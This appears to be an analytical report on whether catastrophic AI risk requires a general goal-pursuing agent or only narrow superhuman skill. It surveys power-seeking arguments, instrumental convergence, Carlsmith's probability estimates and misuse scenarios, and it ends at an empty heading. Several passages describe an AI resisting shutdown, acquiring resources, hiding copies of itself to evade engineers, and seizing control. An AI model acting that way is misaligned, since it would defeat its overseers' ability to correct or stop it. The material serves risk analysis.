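# Whether catastrophic AI risk requires general agency or only narrow superhuman skill

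## The question and the terms it depends on

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of system could do harm on a global scale. One camp thinks the danger starts with a general agent, a system that pursues goals and is competent at most of the intellectual work people do. The other camp thinks a system could be mediocre at nearly everything and still be dangerous enough, so long as it outperforms every human expert at one or two dangerous tasks and is directed by a person or some very simple goal. The camps would regulate different things, because the first view implies that companies can safely build very strong specialised tools as long as nobody turns them into agents, while the second implies that the tools are already dangerous without that change.

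### The two views and how each could be wrong

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the strongest form of the agency view. They name three "pillars of agency": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others and acting on that preference) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They claim that a system needs all three before humans could lose control of it in the way they fear, and that removing any one would deal with most categories of that risk. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives nearly the same criterion: the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Aguirre argues that powerful tools without this combination also carry risks, but that societies can govern them as they govern the risks of other technologies.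 The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has another version, also with three properties.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, published in the AI publication Transformer, states the narrow-skill view well and briefly. Its key claim is that "narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster". For example, a trained biologist who wants to kill people needs only a model with strong biological abilities, not one that can do everything.

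The agency view is a claim about every route to catastrophe, so one credible path that involves no general agent would refute it. The narrow-skill view needs only one such path, so a critic has to rule out all of them. The critic could argue that skill always leaves some further obstacle, such as obtaining materials or overcoming the other side's defences, that only a broadly competent agent can get past. Or the critic could argue that nobody can build the skill in question without also building a general agent along the way. In principle this favours the narrow-skill view, but the outcome depends on whether a proposed path is credible. Paths are easy to propose, but nobody can carry one out to see whether it works, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

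Both sides also concede more than their headlines suggest. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, but they warn that people could use even that to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda. This would be misuse, meaning harm that people intentionally cause with an AI system. Transformer grants that loss of control depends on general AI. Given these concessions, the two positions barely conflict. They still differ mostly on whether people misusing a tool could ever do as much damage as an agent that nobody controls.

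### Narrow, general, superhuman, agentic, jagged

Narrow AI is a system competent in one domain or a few, such as the chess program on a phone. Aguirre distinguishes it from general AI by predictability, which is useful when discussing danger. A strong chess program makes moves its programmers could not have foreseen (otherwise they could beat it), but it will only play chess. General AI is a system competent across most of the intellectual tasks people do, such as a chatbot that helps with a tax form, a lesson plan and a broken spreadsheet in the same afternoon. The range of things it can do may surprise its makers. Some people call language models narrow because they are trained to predict words, but Aguirre thinks this is misleading, since predicting text well takes many different abilities.

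Superhuman skill is performance above the best human experts on a defined kind of task. Pocket calculators have long multiplied better than any person. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces an influential table by Morris and colleagues that sorts systems by performance and breadth. The table classes the calculator as narrow and not AI. Its top grade, outperforming 100% of humans, already includes narrow systems such as the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such skill need not be dangerous. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, used a system trained only to play chess as an example of one that obviously poses no risk of catastrophe. The narrow-skill view therefore has to be about a short list of skills, the ones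 that Kaj Sotala calls crucial capabilities in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*.

Agency is the degree to which a system makes and carries out plans toward a goal without step-by-step direction. On the traditional definition, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a thermostat would qualify. A map application that suggests a route has a little more agency than a thermostat. An assistant that is asked to get someone to Lisbon by Friday, then compares flights, pays, and rebooks when the airline cancels, has a lot more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy, one part of agency, on a six-step scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from a system that can act only as its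 principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight.

Agency comes in degrees, and there is no agreed point at which a system becomes an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, and the leading companies differ. OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anyone who claims that catastrophe requires agency therefore needs to say how much. Bengio and colleagues also note that a user could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. In that case the user and model together form the agent, so inspecting the model alone would miss the agency.

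A jagged capability profile is a mix of abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. For example, an office assistant program might translate a contract into twenty languages much faster than a human translator could, but fail at a job that a competent freelancer would have finished. Jaggedness makes it harder to classify systems as either narrow or general, because a system with broad abilities can be far better at one task than at the rest. Transformer predicts that if progress stays jagged, the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues, from the other camp, hold a compatible view. They doubt that there will be a clear moment when general AI arrives, and expect risk to rise steadily as particular dangerous abilities improve.

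### Three levels of severity

People in this debate use "catastrophic" for events that differ in size by a factor of about a million, and some of the disagreement disappears once they specify which size they mean.

The lowest level of harm comes from Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and not possible without it. The company left out slower social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. It has since dropped the figures, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The old figures are still a useful minimum, and this report calls an event of that size a disaster.

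The middle level, which comes from Sotala, is serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. In this report, "catastrophe" without a qualifier means this level. Much of the earlier discussion focused on whether an AI could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. Sotala wanted a category for an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but still kills hundreds of millions of people.

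The most severe level is existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses a closely related definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's examples include a permanent and dystopian dictatorship. A human regime might establish one using perfectly obedient tools, so even at this level "loss of control" need not mean that an AI has taken over.

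The answer to the main question can change with the level of harm. Suppose a narrow model gives a small hostile group one skill it lacked. A single successful attack could be a disaster. To become a catastrophe, the attack has to kill at least a thousand times as many people, so it must either spread by itself or be repeated while governments respond. Extinction multiplies the toll by roughly another eight hundred, and it is harder than that number suggests because the last survivors are likely to be remote, forewarned and well protected. Somebody or something would have to keep pursuing them. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND Corporation scientist, argues that extinction would not be easy to bring about. If so, a skill that is enough for a disaster may be far too little for extinction, which seems to require persistence and planning as well.

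There may be ways around that. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could turn existential by weakening institutions and making coordination harder, so that the next AI project to go wrong does more damage. Bales goes further and assumes that ordinary agents appear, but never insatiable ones that would conquer the world for a trivial goal. Harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and easier access to weapons then make one another worse until their combined effect is existential. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to explore, and deliberately focuses on how things might go badly, setting aside the chance that AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack. We therefore can't tell from the argument how likely this route is. Even so, supporters of the agency view can't establish by definition alone that an existential catastrophe requires general agency.

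The amount of skill that corresponds to each level isn't fixed either. Sotala observes that how much biological capability would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Anthropic applied the same idea in its 2023 policy, which allowed a model to move to a lower safety level if defences improved.

### Required, sufficient, or merely making it likelier

Drunk driving is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fatal crash, since sober drivers have them too and many drunk drivers get home safely. But it raises the probability a good deal, which is reason enough to forbid it. Writers on AI risk often confuse claims that something is necessary for catastrophe, is sufficient for it, or makes it more likely, and the confusion is easier to spot when the claims are written in symbols.

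Let C be an AI-caused harm at some chosen level, G the involvement of a general agent, and S the existence of superhuman skill in a dangerous domain. The strict agency view is that P(C | no G), the probability of the harm when no general agent is involved, is close to zero. The narrow-skill view is that P(C | S, no G) is too high to ignore. These views conflict only if both sides mean the same C, and only if S without G is a realistic prospect. Supporters of both views can accept the much weaker claim that general agents make the harm more likely, meaning that P(C | G) is greater than P(C | no G).

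For example, an experiment in which an AI agent deceives its operators supports the weak claim but does not show that harm without an agent is impossible. Similarly, "narrow skill is enough" does not imply that agency makes no difference. Bengio and colleagues state a requirement only for loss of control, and they claim that removing a pillar would bring benefits for "most" categories of that risk. A strict requirement would cover all of them.

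"Enough" also needs defining, because no capability is enough by itself. Transformer compares narrow skill to a toddler with a gun. The toddler is deadly only because the gun is loaded and an adult left it within reach. Similarly, when people call a superhuman skill sufficient, they mean sufficient if someone is willing to use it, the necessary materials are available, and defences fail. Much of the disagreement about misuse is about how common these conditions are, which has to be established case by case.

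The causal test in Anthropic's 2023 definition requires that a particular harm would not have occurred without the model. Passing it doesn't show that harms of that kind always require a model, and a model could pass by supplying the last missing piece of someone else's plan. For its stricter safety level, Anthropic instead asked whether access to the model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Researchers call the underlying quantity uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they had without it. A large uplift on one step shows that AI contributes, but showing that it is sufficient requires a further argument about every remaining step.

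### AI in December 2026

For a long time the argument concerned two largely hypothetical systems, the highly skilled narrow tool and the general agent. As late as March 2025, Aguirre could sort existing systems into those that were capable but narrow, those that were general but needed constant oversight, and those that were autonomous but limited in scope. As of December 2026, that sorting no longer works. The leading systems move freely between fields and work as agents, planning and using tools with little supervision, though they are well beyond experts at some tasks and short of them at others. Anthropic's current policy has separate thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for systems with enough autonomy and access to carry out serious sabotage, and for the automation of research, and a single model could cross all of them. The practical question is now whether the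 danger comes from such a model's breadth, its best skill, or its capacity to pursue a goal.

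## Generality and agency as separate dimensions of risk

An AI system can have either generality or agency without the other, though discussions of dangerous AI often treat them as inseparable. Systems can be narrow or general, and they can be agents or only produce an output on request and then stop. This gives four categories, each with at least one well-known example.

| | Not agentic | Agentic |
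|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold (predicts protein shapes) | Stockfish (plays chess) |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5 without tools (answers questions) | Claude with tools (carries out tasks on a computer) |

The borders are rough, since both properties come in degrees.

### What each of the four could do

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it does so more accurately than the most capable scientists. But it can't order materials or run an experiment, so any serious harm requires a person who intends harm, has a use for the prediction, and can carry out all the other steps.

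ChatGPT-3.5 also depends on a person, but it can help with far more tasks. It might give one user dangerous medical advice and help another write a convincing fraudulent email. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such a system's environment "mediated" because its outputs change the physical world only if a human acts on them. That requirement limits harm less when a service has hundreds of millions of users who could act on its outputs.

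Claude with tools can write the fraudulent email, send it, read the reply and try again. It could also cause harm that nobody requested, for example by pursuing a badly worded goal or getting around a restriction. Of the four, this is the only kind of system that humans could lose control of in the sense Bengio and colleagues mean.

The worst thing Stockfish is likely to do is help somebody cheat in a chess tournament.

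### Why a superhuman chess engine is harmless

The chess engine Stockfish has two of the properties that people find most alarming in AI. It is much better than any human at chess, and everything it does serves the single goal of winning. Chess engines have become much stronger since Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they have not become more dangerous. Superhuman skill and the pursuit of a goal are therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe.

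Stockfish is harmless for two separate reasons. Its skill isn't dangerous, and it has no access to anything important. If an engineer connected it to the control room of a power station, it would have that access, but being good at chess wouldn't make it good at sabotaging turbines. A program trained with similar methods to break into computer networks would have a dangerous skill, but it couldn't hurt anyone while the program and its results stayed inside a sealed simulation. If its developers then connected it to the internet, it would become a threat, even though its skill would still be narrow.

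So the grid needs two more dimensions: whether the skill bears on something dangerous, and what access the system has to the world. Access includes people who read the output and act on it, which is how AlphaFold and ChatGPT-3.5 have their effects. (The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about machine intelligence, also thinks that power and access matter more than how clever a system is.)

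If each of the four dimensions is either yes or no, there are sixteen combinations. Twelve of them lack a dangerous skill, access to the world, or both. The other four are the cells of the original grid, with a dangerous skill and access added to each. Both camps agree that the general agent among these four is dangerous, so their dispute is about the other three. Stockfish is in one of the twelve harmless combinations, so it can't settle that dispute.

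Treating each dimension as a yes-or-no question hides the fact that generality and agency can lead to the other two, dangerous competence and access. A system that is competent at most intellectual work will probably be competent at some dangerous work too. An agent can also acquire access it didn't start with, by requesting permissions or persuading people to help. A general agent that is harmless at first because it lacks dangerous competence or access might therefore become dangerous, whereas the chess engine Stockfish will not.

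### How published schemes divide the space

Several researchers have published schemes with more than two dimensions. They disagree about what agency is a property of, and some of the schemes leave out generality or the danger of the skill.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a property of systems. Besides autonomy, they grade efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and they use them to draw up "agentic profiles" of four systems:

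| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets the same grade for autonomy as Claude but is two grades lower on each of the other three scales. The Waymo car is a narrow agent that can do little except drive, yet it gets the highest grade for efficacy because it moves a heavy object among pedestrians and its mistakes are hard to undo.

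Efficacy corresponds only roughly to the access dimension, because a system with complete control of a simulation would get a 3, the same as one with a few limited actions in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these grades heuristics that need refining. Their scheme also has no separate grade for whether a skill is dangerous, so a program that predicts the shapes of harmless proteins and one that helps design toxins could have identical profiles.

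In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger instead classify catastrophes by whose agency causes them and by the level of the AI. The agency might belong to humans who make a mistake, attack deliberately or gamble for profit, to the AI, to several interacting agents, or to nobody. The levels run from existing narrow programs, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to "mature" AI that has taken over the world. For existing narrow AI, their examples include an accident in critical infrastructure, terrorists using AI in biotechnology, and someone using AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They list no catastrophes caused by the AI's own agency at this level. An AI that kills humans for world domination appears only among the young AIs.

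Their table therefore suggests that agency increases with power, although their text is more careful. They point out that a robotic car already has goals, subgoals and a model of its place in the world, and that this limited agency could be enough for a self-targeting weapon. They say narrow AI could be extremely dangerous if its area of strength can harm people. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. They judge that a computer virus with narrow AI would not cause one if it affected only one kind of target, such as home devices or factories, but might if it affected almost all computerised systems and its makers had designed it for maximum damage. They don't estimate how likely this is.

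Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also classifies risks and not systems. There are seven dimensions:

- intent: whether the harm is deliberate
- competency: whether the model causes harm by succeeding or by failing
- entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the causal path is direct or runs through feedback loops
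- reach: whether the harm spills over to third parties
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one

Generality is not one of the dimensions on which Chin compares six catastrophic AI risks. An attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons differs from a cyberattack only in entity, the source of the risk. Humans are the source of the weapons risk, while the source of the cyber risk is "variable", because in theory AIs could carry out a cyberattack without any human involvement. A sudden AI takeover differs from the weapons attack only in entity and intent. However, the AI systems in Chin's examples do differ in generality. The hazard in the biological scenario is a specialised design tool, while the hazard in the takeover scenario is a superintelligence.

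Some of the grades are also hard to accept. Chin marks the reach of a weapons attack as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, but a pandemic would mostly harm people who were not.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat autonomy as a property of how a model is deployed. A company might use a model to answer single questions in one product and run the same model in a loop of planning, action and feedback in another. Much of the autonomy comes from the surrounding software, so examining the model alone can't show how autonomous the system is. For catastrophes that an AI causes by acting on its own, they examine capability, autonomy, access, persistence (how long a process continues) and strategic competence (the ability to anticipate and adapt to how others respond). Strategic competence resembles strategic awareness,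 one of Carlsmith's three properties.

They deliberately don't add or multiply these into a score. A system with little autonomy can still help a malicious user, and a single action can have lasting effects without any persistence. They also say a narrow capability can matter a great deal if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. This scheme is the closest to the four dimensions above, but it includes no measurements, so we can't use it to determine which combinations are most dangerous.

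Other schemes classify agency differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by cause and severity, and list agency as one dangerous capability alongside deception and autonomous replication. The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues grades autonomy separately from performance and generality, as a feature of how humans and the system interact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the framework as precise about the role of autonomy, but notes that it doesn't fully specify how to assign systems to levels.

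Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one component of agency, so on their definition a narrow system can't be highly agentic in every respect. The claim that catastrophe requires a highly agentic system would then partly mean that it requires a broad one. For Sienicki and Sienicki, breadth and autonomy can vary separately, so the same claim would not imply that the system must be broad.

Researchers disagree about whether game-playing programs are agents. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow and very controllable system, and an auction-bidding bot as the example of autonomy. Aguirre thinks systems with only one of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are the least problematic, and those with two are riskier. This is a reasonable first guess, but counting properties leaves out what the skill is for. A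 superhuman tool for designing pathogens would have only one of the three, but could still be dangerous. Aguirre does allow for dangerous tools, comparing tools to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger.

### Millidge's claim that both are necessary

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge claimed that an AI needs both general knowledge and agency to cause an existential catastrophe autonomously, which closely fits the original grid. Millidge defined general knowledge as the result of training on a very broad domain that resembles or includes our world, unlike a board game. Agency meant steering the world toward a small set of outcomes over a long period, not just predicting what comes next. Millidge added that direct ways of acting on the world might be a third requirement. Even a brilliant general agent would struggle to escape if it could only output tic-tac-toe moves.

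The claim doesn't cover misuse. Millidge thought a well-behaved model could help someone design a virus that wiped out humanity, but considered this mainly a problem for law and governance, and thought they could broadly handle it. So even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that every catastrophe requires a general agent.

Millidge argued that very powerful agents are safe as long as they are very narrow, and pointed out that superhuman game-playing programs have existed for years without endangering anyone. But this isn't evidence that narrowness makes agents safe, because programs that play chess or Go act only within the game and their skills are useless for violence. A better test would be a narrow agent with a dangerous skill and an internet connection, like Turchin and Denkenberger's virus. It might still be unable to take over the world, since it couldn't adapt to everything people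 would do to stop it, and that is a plausible argument for Millidge's conclusion.

### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk is based on a confusion between pursuing goals and having broad abilities. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal. If both are true, a superintelligence might pursue a goal fatal to humanity.

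Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on suitable readings, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control needs general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess. A chess program chooses excellent moves but has no information about anything else, including the machine it runs on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure electricity supply and weaker opponents, and becomes a danger to everyone. They object that this computer has stepped outside the "frame" of chess, which takes general intelligence. They compare a foot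 soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Humans who can step back like this can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work out that world domination would help it win at Go couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

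Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An agent that considers changing its goal would judge the new goal by its current one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if doing so would produce more paperclips, which it usually would not. The machine could understand the claim that killing everyone is bad, all else being equal, but would reject it as false by the only measure it uses. Häggström allows for exceptions, for instance if a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclips unless the machine changes its goal. He also leaves open whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, would make a difference.

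Häggström's argument seems stronger. A chess computer's electricity supply affects whether it wins and its opponent's feelings mostly don't, so it isn't arbitrary for the machine to act on the first and ignore the second. But Müller and Cannon are right that improving at chess won't teach a program about electricity. Omohundro's computer is dangerous because it has a broad understanding of the world as well as a goal, which puts it in the general-agent cell. Müller and Cannon still conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk, which is close to the narrow-skill view.

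### Whether the dimensions are independent in practice

All four cells of the grid contain real systems, so generality and agency are clearly distinct, but this doesn't show that they vary independently. Height and weight are also distinct, and many short people are heavy, but tall people still tend to weigh more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly points out that the usual arguments about intelligence and motivation are meant to show only that almost any pairing of the two is logically and physically possible, which doesn't establish how common each pairing is.

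Millidge thought generality and agency were fairly independent in practice as well, because GPT-4 had broad knowledge with little agency and AlphaGo had the reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles offer some support, since the Waymo car is the most autonomous of their four systems but less general than either language model. Four hand-picked systems can't establish a pattern, though. The comparison between the two language models is also less comforting, because generality stays at 3 from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, while autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise by one grade. The later system could reason better and had tools such as browser control.

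Developers can turn a general model into an agent without making it more general. Making a narrow agent general is harder. Giving Stockfish a web browser, for example, wouldn't teach it to read. General systems without agency are unlikely to stay that way, because companies have strong commercial reasons to add tools, memory and longer-running tasks. The leading general models already work as agents, so Millidge's reassurance about GPT-4 applied to a stage that didn't last. Some researchers go further and argue that a sufficiently skilled system will become an agent even if nobody deliberately makes it one.

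Superhuman skill and generality may also be growing together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a clear trend from task-specific systems toward flexible, general-purpose ones. If this continues, many new dangerous skills will first appear in models that can do many other things, and purely narrow examples will be possible but uncommon. Specialised scientific tools like AlphaFold are an exception, but a general agent can run such a tool as part of a longer task. The combination has the tool's skill and the agent's ability to plan how to use it, so testing the two separately could underestimate the risk.

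## The argument that catastrophe requires a goal-pursuing agent

A general agent can use a dangerous tool as one step of a longer plan, but a person can do that too, so supporters of the agency view need to explain why the agent would be worse. Carlsmith (2021) gives a detailed explanation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that AI systems with three particular properties may try to gain power over humans, that people may fail to stop them, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result.

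### Carlsmith's three properties

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy as examples, but not chess.

Agentic planning is roughly agency with plans that rest on a model of the world. AlphaGo qualifies because it works out where its moves will lead and picks the ones that help it win, while a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective.

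A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a planner could predict, about as reliably as a person, what it could do with more computing power or how people would react if it resisted being switched off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

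### From planning to power-seeking

The link between these properties and danger is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as money, computing power, self-improvement and continued operation. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the thesis with an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for more computers.

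Suppose a charity asks an agent to raise as much money as possible over the next ten years. The agent compares plans by how much each would raise. If the charity might switch it off in the second year, plans that prevent this look better, as do plans that get it more computers and bank accounts, even though nobody told the agent to value any of these things. Without planning, the agent would not compare futures at all. Without strategic awareness, it would not notice that being switched off affects the total, and without advanced capability, its attempt to prevent this would probably fail.

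The thesis does not apply to every goal. An agent whose goal is to do nothing, for example, has little use for money. Bales and colleagues also report doubts about particular items on the list. The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that only some of the proposed means are plausibly useful for most goals.

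### How the probabilities multiply

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
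| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do very large damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
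| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called the total of about 5% subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The total is the product of six guesses, so small changes in them can change it a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would have made the total 12%.

Carlsmith put the probability of a trillion-dollar episode of AI power-seeking at 14% and the probability of existential catastrophe at 5%, so he thought people would more likely than not contain such an episode before they lost control permanently. Even a contained episode of that size would exceed the damage threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so his estimates imply that disasters are considerably more likely than existential catastrophes.

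Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe through power-seeking agents. This doesn't show that catastrophe requires an agent. For the strict agency view to hold, the probability of catastrophe without such agents must also be close to zero, which Carlsmith never claims. He describes power-seeking as the most salient route to existential catastrophe from *unintended* AI behaviour, which excludes misuse.

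### What an agent adds that a tool lacks

Carlsmith's case for focusing on agents starts from a comparison with nuclear accidents. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would be working against the people trying to contain it, and might be more intelligent than they are. Carlsmith notes that computer viruses are a closer comparison, but they also lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

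Suppose an ordinary virus disables hospital computers by exploiting one flaw. Once engineers fix the flaw everywhere, the virus can do nothing more. An agent trying to disable the same computers could look for another flaw while the engineers worked, leave copies of itself on machines they had not checked, and stay quiet until they stopped looking. If its first attack failed, it could learn from the failure and try something else.

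According to Carlsmith, an AI that doesn't seek power may still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential. This is a good argument as long as people haven't already given the system a great deal of power. Bales and colleagues point out that they might, for example by letting AI systems control military drones. A badly designed system could then do enormous damage without seeking more power.

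Persistence matters less at the lower levels of severity. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without any planning, so catastrophic harm doesn't require an intelligent adversary. Persistence matters more for extinction. If a pandemic killed 99% of people alive today, more than eighty million would survive, about the population of Germany. They could isolate themselves, have children and eventually rebuild, unless something kept hunting them down. A permanent loss of control also requires somebody or something to defeat every later attempt to regain it.

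An agent could do either of these things for as long as it kept running. A tool lacks the planning and awareness to do so, though people might supply them. Supporters of the narrow-skill view also reply that a single skill, if extreme enough, might leave no survivors to recover.

### How much generality the argument needs

Carlsmith's argument depends more on agency than on generality. His first property is outperforming the best humans at *some* set of powerful tasks, which he explicitly says doesn't require human-level AI or superintelligence. The capability can even come from many smaller systems working together. Bales and colleagues similarly say that the power-seeking argument doesn't rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. They suggest the word "supercapability" for being very good at tasks that help in gaining power.

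Strategic awareness requires some generality. A program that understood only computer networks could not work out that its operators might switch it off, or what they would do if it resisted. But the argument requires only broad understanding at about the level of an ordinary adult, not broad superhuman skill. An agent that was better than any human at hacking, knew roughly how companies and governments work, and was poor at everything else would have all three properties. A rule that applied only to systems superhuman in every field would not cover it.

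Carlsmith admits that his threshold probably includes some systems too weak to be much of a threat, and doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The hacking agent might be one of these weak systems. Even if it could take over computers, it might have to become competent at many other things, such as governing people, before it could keep control of the world.

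### Grace's objections to goal-directedness

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that companies will want AI that pursues goals, but doubts that this AI will pursue them in the dangerous way. The dangerous way is close to utility maximisation, which means always choosing the action that best promotes a fixed set of preferences. A perfect maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. Real systems can only approximate perfect maximisation, and many useful ones may not come near it.

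Grace describes a household robot built from a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded. Grace calls systems like this weak pseudo-agents. A more sophisticated example is an AI that helps Walmart make money. It might forecast sales and plan strategy much as a good executive would, without building technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour it learned.

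Economic pressure might even favour systems that are not strict maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways. If strict maximisers tend to produce bad side effects, customers will avoid them too, at least when those effects fall on the customers themselves. Grace concedes that developers would probably still build systems with more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on other people.

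Another argument for expecting dangerous agents is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit. An AI that noticed this in its own preferences would have a reason to become more consistent, and so more like a maximiser. Grace replies that a confused system might correct itself badly. For example, it could remove one contradiction by changing how it values oranges, but leave the rest of its circular preferences unchanged. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than improvements, but doesn't know.

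Grace argues that nobody has measured how strong these pressures are or how much goal-directedness a disaster would take. Showing that a pressure exists doesn't show that it will be strong enough in time. The goal's time horizon also matters. A person who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend time acquiring resources, and an AI with similarly short-term goals would have little use for world domination.

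Carlsmith's version avoids some of this. He doesn't assume that his systems maximise anything, have simple or long-term objectives, or plan in every situation. A few of many deployed systems might cause a trillion dollars of damage even if they only occasionally seek power. Taking permanent control of humanity would require much more sustained effort, and Grace's weak pseudo-agents would be most likely to fail at this. Grace also thinks that humans, though far from perfect maximisers, already resemble them enough to be alarming. An AI would therefore not need to be more single-minded than a determined person.

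Companies now sell their leading models as agents, so one of Grace's reassuring scenarios has not happened. In that scenario, demand was mostly for systems that transform an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E, and agents at least as agentic as humans were a small part of the economy. It is still unclear whether the models now sold as agents are strong or weak pseudo-agents.

### How Bales and colleagues assess the argument

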